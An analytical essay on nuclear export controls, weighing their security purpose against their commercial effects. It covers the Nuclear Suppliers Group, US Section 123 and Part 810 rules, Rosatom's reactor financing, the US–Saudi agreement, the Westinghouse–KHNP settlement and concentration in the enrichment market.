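The totals fit Gheorghe's theory, but they are small and depend on how she counts. The first period is almost twice as long as the second. It includes the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which had all tested bombs by 1952, when the nuclear market was only beginning to form. Without them, the comparison is four new states in 22 years against two in 16. Gheorghe acknowledges that some scholars do not count India as a nuclear-weapon state from its 1974 test, because India called the explosion peaceful. If India counts from the late 1980s, the figures become three in 22 years and three in 16, and the slowdown disappears.

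Her evidence on trade is more convincing. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell steeply after 1975, and the few later ones came with strict safeguards. No state that began seeking nuclear weapons between 1975 and 1990 obtained them. The recipients cite the same fall in sales as proof that the market is closed to them, so the two sides agree on what the suppliers did but not on whether it was justified.

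South Korea is one example of how the restraint worked. In 1969 the Nixon administration began to reduce American forces abroad and told its allies to do more for their own defence. President Park Chung-hee was alarmed and wanted at least the ability to build a bomb quickly. His government approached Canada for heavy-water reactors and France for a reprocessing plant. American intelligence analysts thought South Korea could have a weapon within ten years.

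The United States first suggested a multinational reprocessing centre as a substitute for the French plant. South Korea was enthusiastic because it hoped to play this proposal off against the French one, so the United States turned to the suppliers instead. France agreed to withdraw if it received compensation. Canada threatened to withhold its reactors unless South Korea cancelled the French plant. The United States warned that it would stop funding reactors it had already sold to South Korea and end all nuclear trade. By January 1976 South Korea was starting to back down.

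The episode is good evidence of a security motive. The American government put its own firms' Korean business at risk, and France gave up a sale it wanted. It is weaker evidence for the cartel as an institution, because the suppliers' group was still forming and had not yet published its guidelines. Most of the pressure came from the United States, acting on two allies and on a buyer that depended on American money.

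Early (2020), in *Article Review 136*, thinks the steady growth of treaties, nuclear-weapon-free zones and export laws explains the slowdown more simply than the balance of power does. He also suggests that suppliers learned from India's test what was unsafe to share, and will never again be as generous as they were in the 1950s. If he is right that suppliers learned this, each would refuse on its own to sell the dangerous plants, and an agreement among them would add little.

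France's behaviour counts against this, at least for the first few years. After the Indian test it was still planning to sell reprocessing plants to both South Korea and Pakistan. In 1978 a French company sold Romania "hot cells", shielded chambers in which technicians can recover plutonium from spent fuel, beating an American firm by offering a lower price and less intrusive inspections. French officials knew about the danger by then, but competition still weakened the terms. But France also belonged to the suppliers' group at the time, so the early cartel did not fully prevent such undercutting.

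Gheorghe's later book, *Market of Doom*, keeps the three periods and adds more countries. China and Israel join India as buyers that benefited from the rivalries of the early Cold War, while Brazil and Iraq are latecomers that faced suppliers acting together. Iraq is an awkward example because Gheorghe's earlier article mentions that foreign assistance had helped its secret weapons programme, which was discovered only in 1991, after a war.

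She expects nuclear weapons to spread faster again as China and Russia challenge the United States. Her main example in 2019 was Saudi Arabia, which wanted enrichment technology and could turn to China if American and Russian terms were too strict. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, from January 2026, also warns that rivalry among the three powers is eroding the cooperation that nonproliferation was built on. In 2020, Early thought it would take another ten to twenty years to tell whether her forecast was right.

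### Why the superpowers worked together

The Soviet Union and the United States cooperated on nuclear exports even though they opposed each other almost everywhere else. Coe and Vaynman, in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), explain this cooperation with a game-theoretic model, in which each government acts on what it expects the others to do. They combine two familiar accounts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In one, the treaty is a grand bargain, in which most states gave up the bomb in return for peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. In the other, it is a cartel that the superpowers imposed on everyone else.

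Coe and Vaynman argue that voluntary restraint and coercion by the superpowers depend on each other. Most states would rather forgo nuclear weapons than live in a world where many states have them, but they will hold back only if they expect their neighbours to do the same. A few want the bomb whatever the others do, and somebody has to coerce them. Coercion takes a lot of resources, so the superpowers can do it only if few states need to be coerced.

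Suppose, for illustration, that thirty states could build a bomb, that coercing any one of them takes the superpowers 1 unit of effort, and that the superpowers are willing to use at most 10 units in total. If five states are determined to go nuclear, stopping them takes 5 units, and the other twenty-five comply willingly because they have less to fear from their neighbours. If the superpowers let the five go ahead, those states' neighbours start their own programmes. Once more than ten states need coercing, enforcement takes more effort than it is worth to the superpowers, and the arrangement fails.

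The superpowers also had to act together, because if one punished a client for seeking the bomb, the other could gain an ally by offering help or protection. The historian Elisabeth Roehrlich notes in Maddux's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017) that Coe and Vaynman call this arrangement collusion rather than cooperation because the two governments reached it in private, sometimes disguised it, and made other states bear the burden. Until well into the 1960s, each superpower had seen advantages in letting selected clients acquire nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers changed their minds because France and China became much more difficult allies once they had the bomb.

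To test the model, they collected data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the treaty or broke its terms, and they report that the reactions fit their predictions. They also document both superpowers pressing reluctant states to accept the treaty, responding together to suspicious nuclear activity, and declining to support states that wanted weapons. They conclude that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, an effect that earlier statistical studies had called into question.

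The historian Leopoldo Nuti, reviewing the article in the same forum, was not persuaded by its account of why the superpowers cooperated. He thinks Moscow worried mainly about West Germany, and that the superpowers came together because each could now destroy the other. He also finds their enforcement less consistent than the model implies. The Soviet Union did not criticise India's 1974 test, partly because a nuclear India could help to balance China. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States needed Pakistan. President Carter's defence secretary said of American objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme, "we will now set that aside for the time being", and Pakistan had the bomb within a decade.

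These exceptions weaken the claim that the superpowers always put nonproliferation first, but Washington and Moscow made them for the sake of alliances, not to win reactor orders.

Under the model, defenders also have a reason to take the recipients' complaint seriously. Enforcement is practical only while most states comply willingly, and access to peaceful technology is part of what they received for complying. If enough of them conclude from the export rules that they got a bad deal, more states could need coercing. A restriction that adds little security but causes wide resentment could weaken the treaty it is supposed to support.

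### Whether restraint on supply still works

The security case assumes that states need suppliers, but Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that they no longer do for enrichment. He studied the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, along with once-secret American and British government assessments, and concludes that nearly any state could build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or materials that exporters can control. By his count, reported in Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), fourteen countries acquired centrifuges with technical and human resources that many of today's developing countries could match. A small centrifuge plant is also very hard to detect. Kemp therefore wants governments to focus more on why states seek weapons and less on controlling technology.

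Defenders can answer that delaying a weapons programme is useful because it gives other governments time to discover it and put pressure on it. In an early study for the US Atomic Energy Commission, the contractor Union Carbide found that even a fairly undeveloped country could secretly build a centrifuge plant for weapons, but would need experienced foreign help to do so quickly. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* adds that Pakistan and Iran later followed this pattern, Pakistan with stolen European designs and Iran with Pakistani assistance. The fact that two determined states looked abroad for centrifuges also suggests that building them alone was harder than Kemp allows, though they may simply have taken the easier route because it was available.

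If Kemp is right, controls on advanced centrifuges may do more to keep out new commercial suppliers than to stop a government that wants a few weapons. A bomb programme can manage with crude centrifuges and a tiny fraction of a commercial plant's capacity, but a company that wants to sell enrichment needs large numbers of efficient, reliable machines, which are much harder to develop without help.

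A different objection is that restrictions on civil reactor trade look hard to justify if civil programmes add little proliferation risk. Nicholas Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), found that states with nuclear energy programmes have not been significantly more likely to pursue weapons than states without them. Among states that did pursue weapons, those with energy programmes were not significantly more likely to succeed.

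Miller does not draw that conclusion, because he attributes much of the result to nonproliferation policy itself. An energy programme makes secret weapons work easier to discover, because intelligence agencies can watch foreign purchases and visible reactors, and safeguards usually come with the equipment. The programme also makes sanctions more painful, because a state that depends on nuclear electricity has more to lose. He calls the old fear that civil programmes would spread weapons partly a "self-defeating prophecy", because it led governments to take steps that prevented this. His finding therefore cannot show what would happen if suppliers dropped their conditions. It also concerns energy programmes as a whole, while Gheorghe is mainly worried about the sale of enrichment and reprocessing plants.

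In Miller's account of sanctions, the dependence that recipients complain about is one of the things that keep civil programmes peaceful. South Korea gave way in 1976 partly because its reactors relied on American financing. A state that made its own fuel and built its own reactors would have been much harder to stop. Making recipients less dependent would therefore weaken security somewhat, even if most of them never want a bomb.

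### Why the motive does not settle the commercial question

The security motive existed before there was an enrichment industry to protect. According to the National Security Archive, the Eisenhower administration worried about centrifuges and sought an agreement with Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to keep the technology secret. John McCone, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, doubted that secrecy would work but thought it "worth trying". The understanding has been in effect since 1960, nine years before ministers from the three European countries agreed to create Urenco.

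But a rule with a security purpose can still make money for the firms it shields, whether or not anyone intended it to. The secrets that the three governments kept for security reasons became Urenco's technology, and keeping centrifuges from a potential bomb-maker also stops a potential competitor from getting them.

An existing supplier's possible gain from keeping out a newcomer depends on how the market sets prices. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, the most expensive supplier sets the price of enrichment, and cheaper producers keep the difference. If the market needs three plants with costs of $80, $100 and $120 per SWU, the price will be about $120 and the cheapest plant will earn about $40 per SWU. If a newcomer with costs of $90 replaces the most expensive plant, the price falls to about $100 and the cheapest plant's margin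 halves. If the cheapest plant produces 4.3 million SWU a year, a rule that kept the newcomer out would be worth about $86 million a year to the plant's owner.

These figures are hypothetical, and the gain is real only if someone would have entered the market without the rule. Rothwell's price estimates are relevant to whether anyone would have. Electricity customers might hardly notice either way, since enrichment is typically no more than 5% of the cost of nuclear power, but the effect on a company's profits could still be large.

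In some cases, supplier states sought market share as a means to security, so the commercial gain was more than a side effect. Gheorghe writes that when the great powers could not form a cartel, they tried to control the market by selling to as many countries as possible, ultimately aiming to monopolise it. American officials in the 1950s wanted a larger share of India's nuclear imports partly to gain influence over what India did. When South Korea ordered its first power reactor, Britain offered a design that ran on natural uranium, which would have made Seoul less dependent on American fuel and freer to pursue a weapon. The United States won the order with help from its Export-Import Bank and political pressure, and the sale served both American industry and American security.

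The word "cartel" adds to the confusion because most people associate it with fixed prices. A price cartel agrees on what to charge, or divides up customers or output to raise prices. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has agreed on conditions of supply. Its guidelines do not set prices for reactors or uranium enrichment, or assign countries to particular sellers, so French, Russian, Korean and American firms can still compete for the same reactor order on cost, financing and delivery.

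For reactors, the agreement mainly stops suppliers from competing by offering weaker safeguards. A buyer can no longer bargain over inspection but still benefits from rival bids. The agreement on enrichment plants is closer to an ordinary restriction on output, because members have agreed to sell almost no plants to states that lack the technology. The 2011 revision made the criteria for a sale explicit, but sales did not become common. Suppliers of enrichment services can still undercut one another, though the limit on plant sales restricts how many new competitors they will face.

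## Whether the rules help or hinder reactor exporters

The United States adds its own conditions to those of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and American reactor exporters complain that this sends customers to Russia and other less demanding sellers. If they are right, the rules hurt one of the established companies that recipient states say the rules protect. Russia's Rosatom leads in orders for new reactors, but this gives the complaint only limited support, because its lead probably owes more to state finance than to lax conditions. American export controls have also helped Westinghouse, the main American exporter, make money from a Korean competitor.

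### The American exporters' complaint

Before an American company can export a reactor, its major components or its fuel, the United States needs a cooperation agreement with the buyer's government under Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The agreement must require, among other things, IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material transferred. The buyer must also get American consent to enrich or reprocess material that the United States supplied or that American equipment helped to produce. Congress then has 90 days to review the agreement and can block it only with a veto-proof majority.

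A separate rule, Part 810 of the federal energy regulations, covers know-how. A company needs authorisation from the Department of Energy to share reactor designs, technical data or expert help with foreigners. The department gives general permission for a list of approved countries. The company must apply for a specific licence for any other country, such as Saudi Arabia.

*Nuclear Export Controls* (Glasgow, Teplinsky and Markus, 2012) sets out the exporters' case by comparing the American rules with those of Russia, Japan, South Korea and France. Four American agencies shared responsibility for licensing exports, while a Japanese exporter dealt with a single ministry. A specific Part 810 licence took from six months to well over a year, and a licence for a first export of a reactor or its fuel usually took a year or more.

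Part 810 was also broader than the international guidelines. For example, the guidelines cover information for developing, producing or using a reactor coolant pump, but the Department of Energy controlled technical information merely related to one.

Consent rights matter to buyers because of spent fuel. A country with one or two reactors may prefer to send its spent fuel abroad rather than build its own storage or disposal site. Under most American agreements, it needs US consent first. Glasgow and colleagues found similar consent rights in many Japanese, Korean and French agreements. Of the five countries, only Russia sought no conditions beyond those in the international guidelines.

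Lawyers wrote the paper for the Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's trade body. One of its comparisons is unfair because it sets the time American agencies actually took against the deadlines in Russian, Japanese and Korean law, which officials in those countries may not always meet. The Department of Energy also revised Part 810 in 2015, after the paper came out. A slow licence does not always mean a lost order, because governments usually negotiate for years before they buy a reactor, and an exporter can often apply during the talks.

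### What Rosatom offers

Russia leads the export market by a wide margin. In the middle of 2025 suppliers were building 22 power reactors outside their home countries.

| Supplier's home country | Reactors under construction abroad | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 19 | China, Egypt, India and Turkey (four each), Bangladesh (two), Iran (one) |
| France | 2 | United Kingdom |
| China | 1 | Pakistan |
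| United States | 0 | – |
| South Korea | 0 | – |

Russia's share was 86%, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index for the three active exporters is about 7,600, more than four times the US threshold for a highly concentrated market. The count exaggerates Russia's current lead because the orders are often ten or more years old and slow projects stay in the count longer. Poland has since committed to Westinghouse reactors and the Czech Republic to Korean ones. The table also leaves out the reactors that Chinese companies are building in China based on Westinghouse's AP1000 design.

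Rosatom can offer a buyer almost everything it needs, and the Russian state often lends most of the money. For the four reactors at El Dabaa in Egypt, Russia agreed to lend $25 billion, or 85% of the cost, at 3% interest. A Russian loan covers 90% of the cost of the plant at Rooppur in Bangladesh.

In Turkey, Rosatom went further and agreed to own the Akkuyu plant. Turkey does not pay for construction, and Rosatom bears the risk of cost overruns. Turkey's state electricity company has promised to buy a share of the output for 15 years at 12.35 US cents per kilowatt-hour. Rosatom also supplies the fuel for the reactors it builds, supported by its large enrichment business. It has agreed to take spent fuel back to Russia for some customers, including Bangladesh and Iran.

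Egypt will pay 3% interest on the Russian loan, or $750 million a year once it has drawn the full amount. At 6%, it would pay twice as much interest. Westinghouse, a private company, cannot lend on this scale and depends on government export credit. The United States and other Western countries have agreed through the OECD to limit how generous such loans can be, but Russia is not part of that agreement.

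Lax nonproliferation rules explain less of Russia's success in exporting reactors. Of the 19 Russian reactors now under construction abroad, 16 are in Turkey, India, China and Egypt. All four countries had Section 123 agreements with the United States when they ordered the reactors, so the lack of an agreement can't have kept American firms out. When Turkey invited bids in 2008, only a Russian-led group made an offer. Iran is the only clear case of a customer that American firms could not have served under any terms.

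American firms also had problems of their own. Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy protection in 2017 after delays and cost overruns on reactors in the United States, a record unlikely to attract foreign buyers.

The rules may still have had some effect, particularly on spent fuel. A buyer that sends its spent fuel back to Russia doesn't have to find somewhere to put it, while an American consent right would make dealing with the fuel harder by requiring a foreign government's permission. But a government that chooses Rosatom for this service wants something the United States doesn't offer for commercial fuel, and relaxing Part 810 would not change that. The service also improves security by removing plutonium from the buyer's territory.

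### The Emirati and Saudi agreements

The United Arab Emirates accepted stricter American conditions than almost any other country. In its 2009 agreement it gave up enrichment and reprocessing, and it also accepted the additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. American officials came to call this combination the "gold standard". Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, counts 26 American agreements in force and finds that only those with the Emirates and Taiwan meet this standard.

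In December 2009 the Emirates chose a Korean group led by KEPCO over French and American-Japanese groups for the main contract, to build four APR1400 reactors at Barakah for about $20 billion. The Emirates built a successful nuclear programme under the strict agreement, but the agreement did not win the main contract for an American supplier.

American industry still benefited. The Korean reactor contained American technology and parts, so the sale depended on American cooperation. According to Asia Business Daily, a 2010 agreement made Westinghouse the supplier of all the coolant pumps and control systems at Barakah and half of the fuel rods. Westinghouse's equipment sales reportedly came to $2 billion, a tenth of the original contract's value.

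Saudi Arabia refused the same conditions for more than a decade. Its crown prince has said that the kingdom would build a bomb if Iran did, so American officials had an unusually good reason to insist on them. The exporters' complaint is strongest here, because American companies could not sell a reactor while the two governments were deadlocked, but no one else sold one either. In 2026 the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, played down the prospect of Saudi enrichment and pointed out that the kingdom did not yet have a reactor.

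The United States and Saudi Arabia signed a civil nuclear cooperation agreement in July 2026, and President Trump sent it to Congress on 24 August. According to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026), the agreement does not require the additional protocol, and the separate safeguards arrangement that replaces it appears to cover only sites where the two countries cooperate. The agreement also leaves open the possibility of uranium enrichment in Saudi Arabia, up to 20%.

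A two-year joint study must first consider whether enrichment would make commercial sense. Davenport (2026), in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*, describes one option in which an American company would build and run the plant in Saudi Arabia without giving the Saudis access to the technology. She also cites a newspaper report that Saudi Arabia may pursue enrichment alone or with another partner after ten years if the study comes out against it.

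In return, the United States has asked for business. The agreement includes what it calls "an unprecedented commercial provision", under which Saudi Arabia will work with the American nuclear industry and "qualified suppliers" on reactors, fuel and the rest of the fuel cycle. PBS's *Critics warn U.S. nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia could fuel proliferation* describes a 30-year deal for American companies alone. The published text does not reserve the work for American companies, but the governments have also exchanged two confidential letters. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) lists increased American nuclear exports as the first benefit.

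Supporters argue that a stricter agreement would have left the Saudi market to China and Russia. Their argument is plausible for reactors but not for enrichment. Menton points out that neither country has shown much interest in giving its customers enrichment technology, so the United States may have made a concession its rivals weren't offering. Other buyers could now ask for the same. The Emirates' agreement allows that country to seek new terms if a neighbour gets better ones.

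*Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (Arab Gulf States Institute, 3 December 2026) expects the nuclear agreement between the two countries to enter into force later this month. Trump has said that cooperation also depends on Saudi Arabia recognising Israel, a condition that does not appear in the agreement's text. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and could make the agreement hard to carry out. Even without these obstacles, American companies would have permission to sell reactors but would still have to win the orders.

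Recipient states suspect that suppliers relax safeguards to win sales, and two American deals lend support to that suspicion. The United States demanded stricter safeguards from the Emirates, which then bought Korean reactors, than from Saudi Arabia, which has promised to favour American ones. Security and diplomacy also shaped the Saudi deal, but its drafters present the commercial terms as a main reason to approve it.

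### Westinghouse against the Korean exporters

South Korea competes with Westinghouse for customers with a reactor, the APR1400, that descends from an American design. Korean companies began to acquire reactor technology from Combustion Engineering, an American firm, in 1987, and a further licence followed in 1997. Westinghouse acquired the original design in 2000. KEPCO and its subsidiary KHNP say their engineers developed the APR1400 themselves. Westinghouse says the reactor still contains licensed technology that the Koreans may use only inside South Korea.

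On 21 October 2022 Westinghouse sued both companies in a federal court in Washington. A week later Poland chose Westinghouse for its first nuclear plant, and three days after that KHNP signed a letter of intent for a second Polish plant. Shin Ji-yeon (2026), in a Korean law journal article on the dispute, sets out what Westinghouse wanted from the court:

- a declaration that the APR1400 contained technology controlled under Part 810;
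- a declaration that the Koreans needed American approval to share it with Poland, Saudi Arabia or the Czech Republic;
- an order to stop them from sharing it outside South Korea.

The Korean companies argued that only the US Attorney General can go to court to enforce the Atomic Energy Act, and that the 1997 licence sent contract disputes to arbitration in Seoul. Judge Amit Mehta agreed and dismissed the case on 18 September 2023, so the companies did not need to prove that the design was their own. He ruled that Westinghouse "lacks a private cause of action to enforce Part 810", as quoted in World Nuclear News' *US court dismisses Westinghouse case against Korea*.

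The judge did not decide whether the APR1400 contained American technology, or whether exporting it would break the licence. Westinghouse said it would appeal, and its energy systems president, David Durham, said the main dispute was over the use of its intellectual property outside Korea. That question was already before the arbitrators, who did not expect to rule until late 2025.

Westinghouse had lost the right to enforce the regulation in court, but it could still hold up a Korean sale by declining to submit the export paperwork. KHNP had tried to file its own export notice with the Department of Energy. Shin reports that the department returned the notice because, on its reading, only an American company, or one under American control, could file. The obvious American company for this technology was Westinghouse, and Asia Business Daily reports that it refused to cooperate.

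This became urgent in 2024, when the Czech utility CEZ chose KHNP over Westinghouse and the French company EDF to build two reactors at Dukovany. Westinghouse appealed to the Czech competition authority that August. Westinghouse (2024) argued that CEZ had required bidders to certify that they could pass on the technology to local suppliers, and that KHNP could not do this without Westinghouse's consent. It separately argued that "only Westinghouse has the legal right to obtain the required approval" from the American government. The company also warned that the choice would move American jobs to Korea, including 15,000 in Pennsylvania, where it has its headquarters.

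The Korean companies wanted to sign the Czech contract in 2025 but could not be sure the arbitrators would decide by then. On 16 January 2025 they settled with Westinghouse. The American and South Korean governments had signed a memorandum on nuclear exports a few days earlier. The US energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, welcomed the settlement as a step towards hundreds of billions of dollars in joint projects, according to World Nuclear News' *Westinghouse reaches agreement on IP with Korean companies*. KHNP signed the Czech contract that June.

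### What a two-reactor order sends to Westinghouse

The companies have kept the settlement confidential, but Korean newspapers published its main terms in August 2025, and members of parliament then questioned company executives about them. The reported terms are:

- a technology fee of $175 million for each reactor the Koreans export;
- $650 million of goods and services from Westinghouse for each reactor;
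- a right for Westinghouse to supply all the fuel for Korean reactors in the Czech Republic and Saudi Arabia, and half of it elsewhere;
- no independent Korean sales in North America, Japan, Britain, Ukraine or the European Union, apart from the Czech Republic;
- a check by Westinghouse that any new Korean design, such as a small modular reactor, is free of its technology before export;
- a term of 50 years, which then renews every five years unless both sides agree to end it.

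Westinghouse would therefore receive $350 million in fees and $1.3 billion in purchases from an order for two reactors, or $1.65 billion before any fuel. The Czech contract is worth about 26 trillion won, or nearly $19 billion at the exchange rate in the same reports, so Westinghouse's share would be about 9%, with the fees alone making up less than 2% of the contract.

South Korean defenders of the settlement use figures like these. An industry official quoted in Financial News' *Contract with the US for Czech Nuclear Power Plant Bid* (2025) said the payments were small compared with the whole contract, and that a long lawsuit might have cost more in lost orders. Defenders also say the Koreans would have had to buy most of the goods and services from someone anyway.

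But the Czech government wants local companies to do 60% of the work, which would leave about 5.2 trillion won per reactor for foreign firms. KHNP's fee to Westinghouse and purchases from it come to about 1.1 trillion won per reactor, which is a little over a fifth of the foreign share if none of Westinghouse's work counts as Czech. The purchases may also replace Korean products. Korean manufacturers have learned to make coolant pumps and control systems since Barakah, and Asia Business Daily reports that KHNP must now buy control systems, among other items, from Westinghouse.

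The $1.3 billion of purchases is revenue for Westinghouse, not profit, because the company has to pay engineers, factories and suppliers to do the work. At a 10% profit margin, the purchases would earn it $130 million. Most of the $350 million in fees would be profit, because Westinghouse developed the technology long ago. It would then make about $480 million in total from a two-reactor order, less than a third of the headline sum.

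The accounts of Cameco, which owns 49% of Westinghouse, are consistent with this. In 2025 Cameco reported that the Dukovany project would add about $170 million to its share of Westinghouse's earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. For the whole of Westinghouse that is about $347 million, almost exactly two technology fees. Cameco's *Quarterly Report* (2026) gives the same $170 million as an increase in revenue, so Westinghouse seems to have had almost no associated costs. Cameco does not call the payment a fee, but that seems the best explanation.

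Ordinary construction work can even lose money. The Korean daily Segye Ilbo (2026) reports that KHNP has had to set aside 1.2 trillion won for losses on its 3.3 trillion won contract at a nuclear plant in Egypt. *KHNP, consortium fail to agree on Czech nuclear plant contract* (Lee, 2026) reports that KHNP's talks with its Korean construction partners for Dukovany collapsed in October 2026. KHNP had offered a fixed price, while the builders wanted to be paid more if the detailed design required more work. KHNP now hopes to find a new contractor by July 2027. As the main contractor, it carries much of the risk of such disputes, whereas Westinghouse appears to have booked its fee before construction began.

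Being shut out of markets could cost the Koreans more than the payments do. KHNP withdrew from projects in Slovenia, the Netherlands and Poland in 2025. The Koreans also need permission to build in the United States, as Cameco confirmed in October 2026 when it commented on a plan announced by the two governments. Under the plan, South Korea would help finance eight American reactors, six AP1000s and two APR1400s. According to World Nuclear News' *USA, South Korea targeting six AP1000 and two APR1400 units* (2026), Cameco expects a one-time waiver of the 2025 settlement for the two Korean reactors. In exchange, Westinghouse would receive about $2 billion of value for each, through licence fees, engineering work, subcontracts and fuel. That is more than twice the reported $825 million for an ordinary export, although the larger figure includes fuel.

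### Export control or intellectual property

Shin argues that the settlement gave Westinghouse what it had failed to win in court, and that export controls helped a private company strengthen its hold on the market. Much of this argument is sound, but Judge Mehta had rejected only the attempt to enforce Part 810. He left the claim under the licence to the arbitrators, who might have upheld it.

Westinghouse would still have had that claim without Part 810. The licence reportedly limited the Koreans to using the technology in South Korea, and CEZ wanted proof that its supplier could pass the technology on. Shin replies that Westinghouse's basic patents have expired and that American law bars royalties on expired patents. But Westinghouse relied on trade secrets, such as computer codes and test data for proving that the reactor is safe, and these can last as long as the owner keeps them secret.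 A fee for using them is a normal outcome of a licensing dispute, though no arbitrator ever ruled on whether $175 million per reactor was a fair price.

If the Koreans had owned all the technology, Part 810 would have given Westinghouse little to bargain with. The regulation applied to the APR1400 only if the design contained American technology. Whether it did was disputed, and both sources of pressure depended on the answer.

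Export control mainly affected the timing. A contract claim could have taken years, and the Koreans might have signed with the Czechs while it was pending and paid damages later if they lost. Because they needed American approval, they had to deal with Westinghouse first. This pressure came from American law, although some Korean reports suggest it came from the Nuclear Suppliers Group. For a reactor sale by a country with full-scope safeguards, the group's guidelines call for assurances from the new buyer, not the original supplier's permission.

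Some of the reported terms have no obvious connection with security. The settlement keeps Korean companies from selling on their own in Sweden or the Netherlands, where there is little fear of a weapons programme, but leaves them free to sell in Saudi Arabia, which is the opposite of what a rule written to stop proliferation would do. The exclusions look like an ordinary division of customers between competitors, and they fit the recipients' complaint better than any other part of the settlement. Export controls did not require this division, but the pressure to get a licence in time probably made it easier for Westinghouse to obtain.

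### Which exporters gain

American export controls help an American company most when a competitor's reactor contains the company's technology, the competitor needs approval by a deadline, and only the American company can apply for it. South Korea's KHNP was in this position in 2024, but Russia's Rosatom is not, because it sells designs descended from Soviet reactors and needs no permission from Washington. The controls therefore give Westinghouse leverage over an ally's exporters but not over Rosatom, its largest rival. By raising KHNP's costs and closing markets to its bids, they may even help Rosatom where the two compete.

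Nonproliferation rules hurt American companies when a buyer wants something that the United States won't allow and can find another supplier, or when the buyer wants to decide for itself what to do with its spent fuel. It is hard to know how often this has decided an order, because governments rarely give their reasons. Saudi Arabia is the clearest example of a delay, and that delay ended with a promise to favour American suppliers.

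South Korea has responded by trying to buy a share of the advantage. *Why Korea's industrial giants want a piece of Westinghouse* (Jo, 2026) explains that, under the October 2026 plan, a Korean group may acquire 5–10% of Westinghouse at a discount if the company sells shares to the public. A small stake would give the Koreans a share of the profits but not necessarily control over licences. In *Korea mulls acquiring Westinghouse stake in US investment package* (Ko, 2026), a Korean nuclear safety campaigner says Toshiba was denied access to American reactor designs even when it owned all of Westinghouse.

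The American government may also become an investor in Westinghouse. Under a partnership with the company's owners, it can earn a right to shares equal to 20% of Westinghouse's stock market value above $17.5 billion, according to Westinghouse. At a valuation of $30 billion, those shares would be worth $2.5 billion. The government that decides whether Korean companies may export American technology would then profit when Westinghouse does well. That would make it harder to assure foreign buyers that export licensing is separate from commerce, even if officials never misused their power.

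The Department of Energy could remove much of Westinghouse's advantage by letting foreign licensees apply for export approval themselves. Officials could still refuse a dangerous export. Westinghouse could still claim payment for its technology, but it would have to persuade an arbitrator and could no longer hold up the sale by declining to apply for approval.

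## Whether controls or economics concentrated the enrichment market

Four firms own almost all the world's enrichment capacity, and no non-nuclear-weapon state has become a major new seller since the supplier states published their guidelines in 1978. Recipient states blame the export controls, but economies of scale could also explain why there are so few firms. If small plants cost too much to run, lifting the controls would have produced few new enrichers.

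### How the first rivals got in

Into the 1970s, the United States sold nearly all the enrichment bought by utilities outside the Soviet bloc. Its three plants used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers that the lighter uranium-235 passes through slightly more easily. Diffusion is economical only in very large plants, and it uses about 2,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity per SWU, compared with about 50 for a centrifuge.

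In the summer of 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission stopped taking new enrichment orders because customers had already reserved all of its plants' output. Foreign utilities that had relied on American supply had a reason to sign with other suppliers. Eurodif, a French-led consortium, opened a diffusion plant at Tricastin in 1978, and Urenco was expanding its centrifuge plants in the same years. The American share of world capacity had fallen to 39% by 1995 and to 14% by 2008.

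Centrifuges lowered the scale needed to compete in enrichment. An operator can start with a few hundred machines and add more as orders arrive. The World Nuclear Association puts the economic size of a centrifuge plant at under 2 million SWU a year, while the Tricastin diffusion plant had a capacity of about 11 million. But a small plant is also easier to hide, so suppliers restricted the technology just as it was making commercial enrichment affordable for more countries.

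### Rothwell's two causes

In *Market Power in Uranium Enrichment* (2009), the Stanford economist Geoffrey Rothwell tried to measure how much market power the enrichers had. He writes that there are few firms because governments used their power to keep newcomers out and because large plants produce more cheaply than small ones.

He put the 2008 shares of world capacity at 47% for Tenex (Rosatom's export arm), 20% for Areva, 15% for Urenco, 14% for the American company USEC, 2% for Japan and 1% for China. These shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index of 47² + 20² + 15² + 14² + 2² + 1² = 3,035, well above the American threshold of 1,800.

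Rothwell also calculated the index with Areva and Urenco as one firm, because both now got their centrifuges from Enrichment Technology Company. Urenco had owned this manufacturer until 2006, when Areva bought half of it to obtain machines for a new French plant. A combined share of 35% raises the index to 3,635. At the time, American merger guidelines treated an increase of just 100 points in a market this concentrated as a likely problem.

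The higher figure is a worst case, because two firms that buy the same machines can still bid against each other for customers. The European Commission had approved the venture on conditions meant to stop either owner from blocking the other's expansion.

To test for economies of scale, Rothwell collected construction costs for five centrifuge plants that companies were building or planning. He found that a plant producing S million SWU a year costs about 0.91 × S^0.76 billion to build, in 2008 dollars. Doubling a plant's capacity therefore raises its building cost by only 69%. It raises the number of workers by only about 35%.

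He then added up the costs of capital, labour, electricity and materials over each plant's life, assuming a real cost of capital of 5% for most centrifuge plants and 2.5% for the Russian and diffusion plants. Capital makes up about two-thirds of the cost of a new centrifuge plant.

| Plant | Process | Capacity (million SWU a year) | Cost per SWU (2008 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novouralsk, Russia | Centrifuge | 12.5 | $35 |
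| Georges Besse II, France | Centrifuge (Urenco type) | 7.5 | $62 |
| Urenco, New Mexico | Centrifuge (Urenco type) | 3.0 | $63 |
| Areva, Idaho (planned) | Centrifuge (Urenco type) | 3.0 | $75 |
| Rokkasho, Japan | Centrifuge (Japanese) | 1.5 | $93 |
| USEC, Ohio (planned) | Centrifuge (American) | 3.8 | $103 |
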